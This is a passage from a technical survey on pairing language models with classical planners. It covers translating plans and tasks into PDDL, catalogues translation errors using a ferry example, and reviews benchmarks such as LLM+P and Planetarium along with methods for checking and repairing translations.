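| Act, with fixed templates | 152 | 13 | 9 |
| Whole plan in PDDL | 106 | 8 | 0 |
| Act in PDDL | 156 | 17 | 17 |
| Random applicable action | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Breadth-first search | 258 | 20 | 8 |
| Planner that finds shortest plans (LM-cut) | 240 | 20 | 13 |
| FF | 260 | 20 | 20 |

The fixed templates replace GPT-4o's natural phrases with stiff ones such as "apply the action 'board' to car c1 and place l1", but the natural phrases worked better overall. In another test, on Blocksworld, the researchers gave the actions and predicates generic names such as "action1" and "predicate3", and GPT-4o solved no problems with either whole plans or Act.

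Choosing one action at a time helped much more here than in the PyPDDLEngine study, where it solved only three more tasks than writing whole plans. In that study, the model could rewrite a rejected plan until time ran out, whereas Stein and colleagues allowed only one attempt at a whole plan. Their simulator's replies also explained why an action had failed. Part of the gain from Act may therefore come from having more chances to correct mistakes.

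In the PDDL versions, GPT-4o read and wrote PDDL itself, so no translation was necessary. It solved 106 tasks with whole plans and 156 with Act, compared with 100 and 174 in English, so translation did not lower the scores overall. However, the comparison also changes the language the model reads the task in. The result varied by domain. With Act, GPT-4o solved 18 of 20 planetary rover tasks in English and 11 in PDDL, but it solved only 7 of the larger ferry tasks in English and 17 in PDDL.

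Working in English also used more input tokens. On the small ferry tasks that all three versions of Act solved, the planning model used an average of 18,027 input tokens in English and 14,210 in PDDL. These figures don't include the translator, which normally needs an additional call for every action. The researchers avoided some of these calls by storing the translator's answers and reusing them for repeated inputs.

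The random method always took an applicable action, yet solved only 13 tasks. GPT-4o had clearly learned something about planning, but classical planners still did better. FF took an average of 0.1 seconds per task, and even breadth-first search, which uses no estimate of the distance to the goal, took only six seconds and solved 258 tasks. On 675 tasks from planning competitions, ReAct solved 179 and breadth-first search 412. (FF solved all 675, but only because the researchers had excluded any task it could not solve.)

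GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the comparison with PDDL still shows that a translator need not be a bottleneck when the planning model has already seen a standard phrase for every action.

### Four mistranslations on the ferry

Suppose a model has written the correct seven-step plan in English, and the translator makes one mistake. The table shows four kinds of error.

| Error | Sentence | Translation | What happens |
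|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped arguments | "Sail to l2 from l1" | sail(l2, l1) | Fails at once, because the ferry is at l1 |
| Wrong object | "Load the first car", meaning c1 | board(c2, l1) | Works, but unloading c1 at l2 fails two steps later |
| Two actions in one sentence | "Load c1 and sail to l2" | board(c1, l1) | Works, but unloading c1 at l2 fails because the ferry never left |
| No matching action | "Tie c1 down", after loading it | board(c1, l1) | Fails, because c1 is already on the ferry |

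Checking the preconditions catches every swap of arguments in the ferry domain. The ferry cannot be at both ends of a crossing, and board(l1, c1) has a place where a car should be. The check could miss a swap in a domain with an action such as tow(c1, c2), in which c1 tows c2, because the preconditions might hold in both orders.

A wrong object is harder to notice. If the translator confuses c1 and c2 once, the plan fails, but if it confuses them in every sentence, it produces the other valid seven-step plan, which carries c2 first. A validator would accept that plan even if the user wanted c1 to go first.

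The translator prompt from Stein and colleagues includes an example that keeps only the first action from a sentence with two. This does little harm in Act, because the simulator reports which action it carried out and the model can output the second one next. In a whole plan, the second action is lost. *ESI-Bench* (2026), which tests models in simulated 3D environments, instead prompts the model once more if an answer contains several actions or a malformed object name.

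If no action matches, Stein and colleagues tell the translator in the same prompt to choose one with a similar meaning if possible, and otherwise to keep the original words. In the ferry plan, translating "Tie c1 down" into a similar action makes the plan invalid, because it tries to board c1 twice. Skipping the sentence would leave a valid plan, since the formal rules don't require tying c1 down. But skipping a sentence is risky when the action is necessary and the translator has failed to recognize it.

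### How small error rates add up

Suppose a plan has n steps and the translator gets each one wrong with probability e. If the errors are independent and any error ruins the plan, the plan survives only if all n translations are right. Each is right with probability 1 − e, so the probability for the whole plan is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 2 percent per step, the seven-step ferry plan is translated without error 87 percent of the time, but a 50-step plan only 36 percent of the time, since 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364. Translating 90 percent of 50-step plans without error would require an error rate of about 0.2 percent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that this probability is at most exp(−en), where e is the error rate and n is the number of steps. This gives a quick estimate. For the 50-step plan with a 2 percent error rate, en = 1, so the limit is about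 37 percent.

Real errors are rarely independent. A translator may handle some domains perfectly and others poorly. If it makes no errors in half the plans and gets 4 percent of the steps wrong in the other half, its average error rate is still 2 percent, but about 56 percent of the 50-step plans contain no errors because the errors are concentrated in fewer plans. If the errors were instead spread evenly, with exactly one in every 50-step plan, the rate would again be 2 percent, but every plan would contain an error.

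*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests models on long chains of dependent software tasks, shows how far the formula can be from actual results. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 94.9 percent of the tasks when it did each one separately, so the formula predicts that it would complete about 35 percent of chains of 20. It completed 72.7 percent. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which did not check every earlier task in a chain. The researchers also suggest that a model that does well on the early tasks in a chain tends to do well on the later ones.

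The formula also assumes that nobody corrects errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives it for long tasks in general, but points out that models may correct their mistakes and that their accuracy is not constant over a long task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline for the same reasons. With feedback like that in Act, a swapped argument may add only one step. The 36 percent figure applies most directly to a whole plan that nobody checks or repairs.

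Testing complete plans avoids these assumptions. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), for example, 98.1 percent of correct plans still worked after a language model converted them into the required form. A system can also translate only the goal, or both the goal and the rules, and let a search program find the steps. *TESS* (2026) translates only the goal, with 96.0 percent accuracy.

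### Matching to all actions or only to the applicable ones

A translator can look for the intended action among all ground actions or only among those applicable in the current state. In the ferry task, a translator that always returns one of the ten ground actions produces well-formed output, but the action may be impossible when the plan reaches it. If the translator always returns an action from the current list of applicable actions, the proof for list-restricted choice applies, and the whole sequence is executable even if some of the chosen actions aren't the ones the model meant.

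The plan that loads both cars before sailing is impossible. The table shows what a translator might do with this plan if it had to match each sentence to an applicable action.

| Sentence | Applicable actions | Possible match |
|---|---|---|
| Load c1 at l1 | board(c1, l1), board(c2, l1), sail(l1, l2) | board(c1, l1) |
| Load c2 at l1 | debark(c1, l1), sail(l1, l2) | debark(c1, l1) |
| Sail from l1 to l2 | board(c1, l1), board(c2, l1), sail(l1, l2) | sail(l1, l2) |
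| Unload c1 at l2 | sail(l2, l1) | sail(l2, l1) |
| Unload c2 at l2 | board(c1, l1), board(c2, l1), sail(l1, l2) | board(c2, l1) |

All five actions can be executed, but neither car reaches l2. The second sentence is an instruction to board c2, but the translator selects the action that takes c1 off the ferry. By the fourth sentence, only one action is applicable, so the translator would select it whatever the model had written. If the translator had matched the second sentence against all ten ground actions, it would have selected board(c2, l1), and a simulator would have reported that the ferry was full.

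Removing options can also make the matches worse. When Guo and colleagues removed the 20 most explicit of the 90 gestures in their game, accuracy on the same requests fell from 63 to 53 percent. Some of the removed gestures had been the best matches for requests such as pushing someone away, so the program chose others that fitted less well.

*InquiTree* (2026), which tests how AI agents conduct research, compares an agent's words only with the options available in the current state. If no option scores above a similarity threshold, the program treats the action as invalid and leaves the state unchanged. This keeps the program from substituting some wrong actions, but others can still score above the threshold.

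A program can also compute both matches. If the most similar action overall is not applicable, the model's sentence probably described an impossible step. The program can then return the unmet precondition to the model and prompt it for another step, instead of carrying out a different action.

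## Translating the whole task into PDDL

In task translation, a language model describes the task in PDDL, and a classical planner finds the plan. The model has to get the facts of the task right, but it doesn't have to work out which actions solve it. If the model instead writes a plan in English, it does the planning itself, and any mistakes in the plan remain after translation.

### LLM+P

An early system of this kind is *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). It works in four steps:

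1. A person supplies the domain file and one worked example, which consists of a small task in English and the matching problem file.
2. GPT-4 reads the English description of a new task and writes its problem file.
3. Fast Downward reads both files and searches for a plan.
4. GPT-4 puts the plan into English, or a robot carries it out directly.

For the ferry, the description might read, "Cars c1 and c2 and the empty ferry are at l1. Both cars should be at l2." A correct translation is the problem file "two-cars" from the introduction. Given this file, the planner returns the seven-step plan.

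The planner searches systematically, so it can go back when a choice doesn't lead to the goal. Some planners also guarantee an optimal plan, meaning the shortest or lowest-cost one. In a demonstration by Liu and colleagues, a user asked a robot to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. In GPT-4's plan, the robot took the bottle to the pantry and then went back for the can, at a cost of 31. The planner's route passed the recycling bin on the way to the pantry and had a cost of 22.

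Task translation also needs few model calls. LLM+P makes one call to write the problem file and one to put the plan into English, whether the plan has seven steps or fifty. The same domain file can be reused for every later ferry task, and if a third car arrives, someone can add it to the problem file and rerun the planner without the language model.

All these advantages, including optimality, depend on the PDDL matching the English description, because the planner can't correct a rule, fact or goal that was mistranslated.

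Liu and colleagues tested LLM+P on 20 tasks in each of seven domains, with 200 seconds of search per task. They first ran a version of Fast Downward that guarantees optimal plans. Where it ran out of time, they used LAMA, which doesn't guarantee optimal plans. The table compares the results with plans that GPT-4 wrote itself after seeing an example. Where they give only one figure for LLM+P, it appears in both columns.

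| Domain | GPT-4 plans directly | LLM+P, optimal plan | LLM+P, any plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Storage (moving crates) | 25% | 85% | 85% |
| Termes (building with blocks) | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (changing tires) | 15% | 10% | 90% |

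In total, GPT-4 solved 24 of the 140 tasks directly, and LLM+P solved 97. Liu and colleagues write that LLM+P finds an optimal plan for most problems, but the percentages for optimal plans add up to 64 of the 140 tasks. Proving that a plan is optimal takes much longer than finding a plan, as the results for Barman and Tyreworld show. The researchers also had GPT-4 search for plans itself by listing possible actions and rating partial plans. This version solved five tasks and usually ran out of time.

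Without the worked example, LLM+P solved no problems in any domain. The prompts printed in the paper do not include the domain file, so GPT-4 had to guess the names of the predicates. In one Blocksworld task, it wrote (empty) where the domain has (arm-empty), and it did not state that the bottom block was on the table.

### What a wrong translation does

Some translation errors stop the process at once, while others produce a plan that looks correct. The table gives a ferry example of each possible consequence.

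| Consequence | Error in the ferry files | When the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| The planner cannot read the file | "preconditions" instead of "precondition" | Immediately |
| The planner finds no plan | (different l2 l1) missing from the initial state | After the search |
| The plan fails when someone carries it out | (empty-ferry) missing from the preconditions of board | In a simulator with the true rules, or on the ferry |
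| The plan runs but serves the wrong goal | (at c2 l2) missing from the goal | When someone compares the result with the request |

A file that the planner can't read wastes time but never leads to a bad plan. Weaker models often write such files. Huang and Zhang examined 20 failed Blocksworld translations from each of several models and found syntax errors in all 20 from Llama 3.1 70B but in only three from the smaller Gemma 2 27B. Open models repeatedly made the misspelling shown in the table.

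If the planner finds no plan, the cause is less clear. In the table's example, the ferry can sail from l1 to l2 but not back, so it can never fetch the second car. Most of LLM+P's failures were of this type. In Floortile, for instance, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, so the robots could not reach them. An invented rule can also make a task unsolvable. If the translation allows the ferry to sail only with a car on board, the ferry has to bring the first car back each time. The planner finds no plan whether the translation is wrong or the request really is impossible, and on a large task it may run out of time before proving that no plan exists.

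An omitted fact can also make the plan longer without breaking it. If the ferry could sail to a third place, l3, it could get back from l2 to l1 through l3 even without the fact (different l2 l1). The planner would return an eight-step plan as optimal, and that plan would work, but the real ferry needs only seven steps.

### A five-step plan for the ferry

Suppose a language model writes the domain file too and leaves one precondition out of board:

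```
(:action board
  :parameters (?c - car ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?c ?p) (at-ferry ?p))
  :effect (and (on ?c)
               (not (at ?c ?p))
               (not (empty-ferry))))
```

The file parses, and the task has a solution. In fact, it has a shorter one than before, because the ferry in this model can take both cars at once. An optimal planner might return this plan:

| Step | Action | In the faulty model | On the real ferry |
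|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | board(c1, l1) | Applicable | Works |
| 2 | board(c2, l1) | Applicable | Fails, because the ferry is full |
| 3 | sail(l1, l2) | Applicable | Not reached |
| 4 | debark(c1, l2) | Applicable | Not reached |
| 5 | debark(c2, l2) | Applicable | Not reached |

No shorter plan exists, since both cars have to board and debark and the ferry has to cross at least once. The four plans of this length differ only in the order of boarding and debarking. All four load both cars before sailing, so they fail at the second action, but a validator that uses the same faulty files accepts them.

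The correct seven-step plan is still valid in the faulty model, because dropping a precondition makes more sequences possible and rules none out. A planner that doesn't look for the shortest plan might return it, but an optimal planner never will, because the faulty model also allows a five-step plan. A missing precondition that opens up a shortcut is therefore more dangerous with an optimal planner.

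A missing delete effect also allows shortcuts. If sail doesn't delete the ferry's old location, the ferry is at both l1 and l2 after one crossing. A plan can then carry c1 across, unload it, board c2 at l1 without sailing back, and unload c2 at l2. This plan also has five steps, and its fourth action fails on the real ferry.

A missing add effect usually rules out actions that should be possible. In some of the Blocksworld rules that Huang and Zhang examined, GPT-4o's unstack action did not make the lower block clear after the arm lifted the upper one off. Under those rules, the arm can't then move the lower block or put anything on it.

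A wrong goal is the hardest error to detect. If the request is to take both c1 and c2 to l2 but the translation leaves out (at c2 l2), the planner returns board(c1, l1), sail(l1, l2), debark(c1, l2). Every action works on the real ferry, and a validator with correct rules but the same incomplete goal accepts the plan. Only a comparison with the original request reveals the omission.

### Goal, problem file or both files

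How many of these errors are possible depends on how much the language model writes. For the ferry with two cars, the amounts are:

| What the model translates | What it receives in formal form | What it writes for the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Rules, objects and, if needed, the initial state | 2 goal facts |
| The problem file | Rules | 4 objects, 6 initial facts, 2 goal facts |
| Both files | At most the names and parameters of the actions | All of the above, the predicates, and 3 action schemas with 15 preconditions and effects |

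If a person has written a correct domain file, the faulty version of `board` can't arise. If software also supplies the initial state, for example from a warehouse database, only the goal can be wrong.

As the task grows, the problem file gets longer but the rules stay the same size. With 20 cars and 10 places, the ferry's problem file has 112 initial facts and, if every car has a destination, 20 goal facts. Of the initial facts, 90 state that two places are different, and a program could easily add these.

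### Planetarium: solvable but wrong

To measure how often a problem file is right, a test has to recognize that different files can describe the same task. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, developed a test that does this for files with the same domain file. It has three steps:

1. Turn each problem file into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact, and lines from each fact to the objects in it.
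2. Add to each goal all the facts that are true in every reachable state satisfying that goal.
3. Look for a one-to-one matching of objects that turns one graph into the other.

In the ferry example, adding (empty-ferry) to the goal doesn't change the task, because the ferry must be empty if both cars are on land at l2. The second step adds this fact to the shorter goal, so the two files count as equivalent. Adding (at-ferry l2) does change the task, because it rules out a plan that ends with the ferry back at l1. The cars can have different names in the two files, because the third step matches objects regardless of name. If a description asks for a tower of three blocks without naming them, the test accepts any choice of blocks.

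Zuo and colleagues prove that the test is always correct, but someone has to program the second step for each domain. They did so for three: Blocksworld, Gripper and a simplified Floortile. They used templates to generate 145,918 pairs of descriptions and problem files. The models had to write each problem file from its description and the domain file.

GPT-4o's results in 2024 showed how little it means that a planner can solve a file:

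| Property of the file | Share of GPT-4o's files |
|---|---|
| Parseable | 96.1% |
| Solvable | 94.4% |
| Equivalent to the correct file | 24.8% |

Only about a quarter of the solvable files described the right task. For the rest, a planner would have returned a plan for a different task.

Part of this gap comes from formal errors. The domain files for Blocksworld and Gripper have no object types, but the models kept declaring them, probably because many published versions of these domains have types. When Zuo and colleagues ignored the types, accuracy rose sharply. Some of the files counted as wrong therefore contained the right facts and would have needed only small corrections.

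Other errors came from descriptions that state the facts indirectly. An explicit description states each fact directly, such as "b2 is on b3". An abstract one might say that the blocks form two towers and the goal is to turn each upside down. The model then has to work out the final position of every block before it can write the goal. Abstract descriptions and large tasks were especially difficult.

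Newer models do much better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave three models about 60 Planetarium tasks each in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. The table shows how often each model's first file was equivalent to the correct one, with and without a worked example from the same domain.

| Model | Without an example | With one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 40% |
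| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | 98% |

The worked example that LLM+P needed hardly matters for the two strong models, though they also had the domain file. The results aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's. Rosa and colleagues' tasks in these domains, some of them from another collection, averaged about 18 facts, whereas fewer than 3 percent of the tasks in the full Planetarium collection have 20 or fewer. The new prompts also contained detailed instructions, such as to use only types that fit the domain file.

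Even with GPT-5.5, four of the 59 PDDL files written without a worked example described the wrong task despite passing every available check. After up to two rounds of repair, all 59 parsed and produced a plan that VAL accepted, and a language model that compared each file with the description found no errors.

### Ninety goals for testing games

Translating only the goal is much easier. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested this in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* for Filuta AI, a company that uses planners to test video games. An expert writes the rules of a game once, software reads the initial state from the game, and a tester only has to say what situation the test should reach.

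Employees of the company where the researchers work wrote 90 goals in everyday language. More than half the goals came from people who had never written PDDL and could not see the domain files. Four of the eight domains resembled video games, and the other four were standard planning domains.

Half of the goals could not be expressed with the given rules and objects, and the correct answer to these was a refusal with a short explanation. On the ferry, "wash both cars" would be such a goal, because no predicate describes whether a car is clean. "Take c1 across first" would be another, because a STRIPS goal describes only the final state.

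| Model | Correct | Translated an impossible goal | Refused a possible goal | Invalid syntax | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 15.8 s |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8.3 s |
| OpenAI o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 11.5 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4.1 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 s |

The study appeared in September 2026, but all six models date from 2025. Together they made 33 errors in 540 answers, and only one was a syntax error. In 18 cases, a model wrote a formal goal for a request that the domain could not express. This is the most dangerous mistake in the table, because the planner may find a working plan for a goal that leaves out part of what the tester wanted. Based on the percentages, a model translated a possible goal into valid PDDL with the wrong meaning in at most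 about five cases.

These scores are far above GPT-4o's 24.8 percent on Planetarium, but the tasks are very different. A problem file must contain every object and every relevant fact, and one missing fact makes it wrong. If a model gets each fact right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets a two-fact goal right 98 percent of the time, but a 60-fact file only 55 percent of the time. The models in the game study were also given the objects and their types, so they could not fail by inventing types.

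The scoring also differs. In the game study, Balyo and colleagues counted any refusal of an impossible goal as correct, without checking whether the explanation made sense. A model that refused every request would score 50 percent there and zero on Planetarium. The game study also used models newer than GPT-4o. The wording in that study was probably harder, though, because people wrote the goals informally, while templates generated the descriptions in Planetarium.

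The researchers first included the whole problem file in the prompt, but accuracy dropped on tasks with many initial facts, so they replaced the file with a list of objects. The models also translated many impossible goals until the prompt listed reasons why a goal might be impossible to express.

### Natural wording

People rarely describe a task in the detail a planner needs. Someone who says "the ferry takes one car at a time" doesn't add that the ferry must be empty before a car boards, that boarding makes it no longer empty, and that it is empty now. A translator has to infer all three. If it misses the precondition that the ferry must be empty, it produces the faulty ferry model with its five-step plan.

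To test the effect of wording, Huang and Zhang had models write both PDDL files from three descriptions of the same tasks. The most formal version lists each action's preconditions and effects almost word for word from the PDDL. A middle version uses ordinary sentences but still explains terms such as "clear". The natural version gives only general rules, such as that the robot arm can move just the top block of a stack. GPT-4o wrote and paraphrased the natural texts, and the researchers checked that each contained enough information for a person to solve the task.

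All the models did better the closer the text was to PDDL. With the natural texts, they often left out the predicate "clear", because no sentence said that the top block of a stack has nothing on it. The planner then found no plan or a wrong one. GPT-4o's 60 correct plans for 100 Blocksworld tasks, mentioned earlier, came from the most formal descriptions, so that number is higher than it would be with ordinary language.

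When a task is described formally, translating it into PDDL can be little more than copying. Gemma 2 models wrote almost perfect PDDL from the most formal descriptions of a version of Blocksworld with nonsense names for everything, although they did poorly on ordinary Blocksworld. A high score on formal descriptions is therefore weak evidence that a model will infer the rules a real user leaves unstated.

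### Large tasks and short descriptions

As a task grows, planning gets harder much faster than translation does. In Blocksworld, more blocks mean more facts for the model to write, but the number of possible arrangements grows far more quickly. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on 200 Blocksworld tasks with 5 to 100 blocks. The models received the domain file and a description that listed each fact.

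None of the three models solved more than 20 percent of the 30-block tasks when planning directly. When translating instead, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a correct problem file every time, even for 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, stayed above 70 percent up to 80 blocks but fell to 30 percent at 100 blocks. It recovered to 100 percent when it translated one sentence at a time and a program joined the results. This works because each sentence in these descriptions states one fact, but it requires one model call per sentence.

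Jiang and colleagues counted a translation as a success if its problem file exactly matched the correct one, whether or not a planner solved the task, because the planner often ran out of time on larger tasks. Treating a correct translation as a solved task is a mild assumption in Blocksworld, where every task has a solution and a simple rule can find one. In other domains, the planner may run out of time even when the translation is perfect.

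Real descriptions of large tasks are often short. One sentence can say that 500 cars are at l1 and that the even-numbered ones should go to l2 and the others to l3. The problem file for this sentence has about a thousand facts, and a model that writes them one by one can easily skip some or lose count. Jiang and colleagues had models write a program that generates the file instead. For the ferry, the main part could be this:

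```
for i in range(1, 501):
    init.append(f"(at c{i} l1)")
    place = "l2" if i % 2 == 0 else "l3"
    goal.append(f"(at c{i} {place})")
```

A program that generates the PDDL stays the same length even for 5,000 cars. The researchers tested this approach in four domains, including one about serving sandwiches to children. When writing PDDL directly for 300 children, Gemini 3 Flash got 80 percent of the files right and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 90 percent. Neither could complete the task for 1,000 children. When the models wrote programs instead, the strongest ones kept their accuracy across all the sizes in the main benchmark, which went up to 100 children. On the larger tasks in two domains, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 1.5 to almost 4 times as many reasoning tokens to write the PDDL directly as to write a program.

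A generating program can also repeat one mistake hundreds of times. In a small sample of failures by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the sandwich domain, every error was in the loop that assigned children to tables. If the ferry program swapped l2 and l3, the planner would still find a plan, but it would take all 500 cars to the wrong place.

### When translation beats direct planning

Whether translating works better than planning directly depends on the model and the size of the task. On Huang and Zhang's formally worded Blocksworld tasks, GPT-4o solved 60 of 100 by translating and 33 by planning directly. With nonsense names, it solved 70 by translating and none by planning directly. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, gained no such advantage from translating because it was a strong planner. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, did better by planning directly on the more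 complex delivery tasks.

Those models are old, but the pattern continues. On the PlanBench tasks described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash did equally well with both methods. On the much larger Blocksworld tasks, its direct plans mostly failed while its translations stayed correct. A strong model may therefore need translation only for large tasks.

A model can also translate the task into a formal language other than PDDL. In *Scaling LLM Planning*, Kang (2025) had open models translate business workflows into JSON, a common data format that many models can write more easily. Each action in a workflow needs some information and produces other information. A visa application, for example, needs a passport and an address. The JSON file lists the actions, the known information and the goals, and a program can convert it into PDDL by fixed rules.

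The 2,296 workflow tasks were easy, with shortest plans of at most eight steps. The best model at planning directly, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote valid plans for 85 percent of the solvable tasks and shortest plans for 69 percent. When used as translators, the same model and DeepSeek-V3 wrote complete JSON files every time and invented nothing. A planner easily solves tasks of this size, so a correct file is almost always enough to get a shortest plan. The planner can also show that a task has no solution, which was difficult for all the language models.

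Most of the other models didn't benefit from this advantage. Llama 3.1 8B, Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B failed to write valid JSON in more than 90 percent of their attempts. DeepSeek-Coder 33B wrote valid files, but on average they contained more than six invented elements and lacked more than six required ones. The descriptions also named every action's inputs and outputs, so even the perfect scores were for translating text already close to the formal version.

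## Finding and repairing translation errors

Software can check a translation at several points, from when the language model writes a word to when someone carries out the plan. The table lists five checks in that order, each with a ferry error it catches and one it misses. The check in the next row catches the missed error, except in the last row.

| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
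| Grammar-constrained decoding | "preconditions" instead of "precondition" | A precondition (free-ferry), when the file declares only (empty-ferry) |
| Parser and type checker | The undeclared (free-ferry) | (different l2 l1) missing from the initial state |
| Solvability test | The missing (different l2 l1) | (empty-ferry) missing from the preconditions of board |
| Comparing the plan with the description | A plan that loads both cars at once | The same missing precondition, if the planner happens to return the seven-step plan |
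| Comparing the files with the description | The missing precondition, whatever the plan | c2 being too tall for the ferry, if the description doesn't mention it |

### Allowing only grammatical PDDL

The masking that restricts a model to a list of applicable actions can also restrict it to a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are well formed. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this grammar-constrained decoding.

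A general PDDL grammar doesn't include the names that a particular file declares, so it allows undeclared predicates such as (free-ferry). If the domain file already exists, a developer can build its predicates into the grammar. The grammar will still accept both (at c1 l1) and (at c1 l2), even if only one matches the problem, because both are well formed.

Kagitha and colleagues tested a PDDL grammar with Qwen2.5-32B on Blocksworld. The generated PDDL files had no syntax errors, but 98 percent of them led to no plan or a wrong one. They suspect that the strict grammar suppressed tokens the model needed to get the meaning right. The grammar may not be the only cause, since the newer Qwen3 32B, with a basic prompt and no grammar, solved only 7 percent of the Blocksworld tasks.

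Another explanation, from *CRANE* (2025), is that a grammar that permits only the final answer leaves a model no room to write out its reasoning first. The paper proposes a larger grammar that allows reasoning steps before the answer.

### Sequential Monte Carlo: several drafts at once

Masking looks only one token ahead, so it can lead a model into an opening that is grammatical but has no good continuation. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, instead aim to draw complete texts from the distribution

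g(x) = p(x) · Φ(x) / Z

Here p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the text x, Φ(x) is a score from one or more tests, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A text that fails a yes/no test has Φ(x) = 0. Sampling exactly from g usually takes too much computation, so the method approximates it with several drafts, each of which has a weight. It repeats three steps until every draft is finished:

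1. Extend each draft by one token, using the grammar mask.
2. Multiply the draft's weight by L, the share of the next-token probability that the mask left in place, and by the change in its score on any slower tests.
3. Draw a new set of drafts from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

Suppose two drafts have equal weights, and the mask leaves 90 percent of the probability for the first but only 5 percent for the second. Each place in the new set then goes to a copy of the first draft with probability 0.9/0.95, or about 95 percent. The second draft is probably in trouble, because nearly everything the model would have written next is ungrammatical. A draft that fails a yes/no test gets a weight of zero and disappears. (In practice, the program redraws the set only when a few drafts hold most of the weight.)

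Loula and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write PDDL goals for Blocksworld tasks from Planetarium, using ten drafts. Their semantic test simulated a correct plan and checked whether its final state satisfied the goal facts written so far.

| Method | Correct goals |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 6.3% |
| Grammar mask | 8.6% |
| Grammar mask, with the semantic test applied to finished drafts | 28.9% |
| Grammar mask, reweighting and resampling, without the semantic test | 40.1% |
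| Grammar mask, reweighting, resampling and the semantic test | 41.9% |

Once the method resampled its drafts, the semantic test added less than two percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The test also can't detect missing goal conditions. A ferry goal that leaves out (at c2 l2) would pass, because a state that satisfies the full goal satisfies every part of it. And the test needs a correct plan, which someone about to run a planner doesn't normally have.

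### Parser errors and how to report them

A parser reads the finished file and can report an error to the model for correction. *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu) compares three ways of writing a domain file across nine models and about 100 domains, allowing up to three corrections per file. The precondition score in the table compares each generated action with the original, and missing and extra preconditions both lower it.

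| Way of writing the domain file | Parses at first | Parses after corrections | Precondition score after corrections | Model calls per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file at once | 32% | 87% | 57% | 2 |
| One action at a time | 65% | 93% | 64% | 6 |
| Parameters, preconditions and effects separately | 61% | 93% | 64% | 15 |

Writing one action at a time gave the best balance, since splitting the actions further more than doubled the calls and improved nothing.

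The wording of error messages matters too. When the checker reported which type it found and which it expected, and the lines of the file were numbered, 91 percent of o3-mini's whole-file attempts parsed after correction. The figure was 84 percent in an earlier study that used a less informative checker.

Correction worked much better on some kinds of errors than others. When models wrote one action at a time, three rounds of correction reduced syntax errors from 175 to 43 and declaration errors, such as undeclared names, from 105 to 10. Errors in the use of types and arguments rose from 35 to 40. The parser reports only one error at a time, so fixing one can expose another.

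A correction can also damage an action's meaning. The correction prompt contained the faulty PDDL and the error message but not the original description, so the model could get the PDDL to parse by simplifying an action. When Tantakoun and colleagues checked the syntax after every action, models often wrote incomplete actions, and GPT-4.1's score for effects fell from 71 to 63 percent.

Some inconsistencies don't cause parsing errors. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) gives the example of a file with both (tile-clear ?t) and (tile-free ?t), two names for the same property. If one action makes a tile "clear" and another requires it to be "free", the second action may never become applicable.

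### Building the problem through tool calls

A model can also describe a task without writing PDDL. *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, a 2026 planning workshop paper by Saraiva and Kirste, presents a system in which the model calls tools to add objects, initial facts and goals, one at a time or in batches. Unified Planning, a software library for planning, stores the problem and checks each addition against a domain file supplied by a person. For example, it rejects facts that refer to undeclared objects or have the wrong number of arguments. The model receives the updated problem after every change and can undo a single declaration without rewriting the rest.

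The test had 2,550 problems, split equally between Blocksworld, a delivery domain and a domain about planetary rovers. A translation counted as correct only if it had no missing or extra declarations.

| Model | Wrong translations with tools | Wrong translations writing PDDL | Invalid plans with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6 (0.24%) | 180 (7.06%) | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15 (0.59%) | 141 (5.53%) | 12 |

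The library rejected 1,612 of 92,845 tool calls, and 43 percent of the rejected calls would have made the problem wrong. It can't reject a well-formed fact that is false, such as (at c1 l2) for a car that is at l1. Most of the remaining errors involved missing or extra initial facts.

Before the planner runs, the system has the model check its translation of the problem against the user's request. This check corrected a wrong translation in 2.7 percent of runs. Saraiva and Kirste call such repairs infrequent, but 2.7 percent is several times the final error rate. The models that wrote PDDL went through the same check, so it doesn't explain the tools' advantage.

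Working in small steps may not explain it either. Of the runs in which the model at some point declared a whole problem in a single call, 99.5 percent ended with a correct translation. The checks and the simpler data format may matter more, but the PDDL version had neither, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The descriptions also came from templates, which makes them easier to translate than ordinary requests.

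### Files that allow too much

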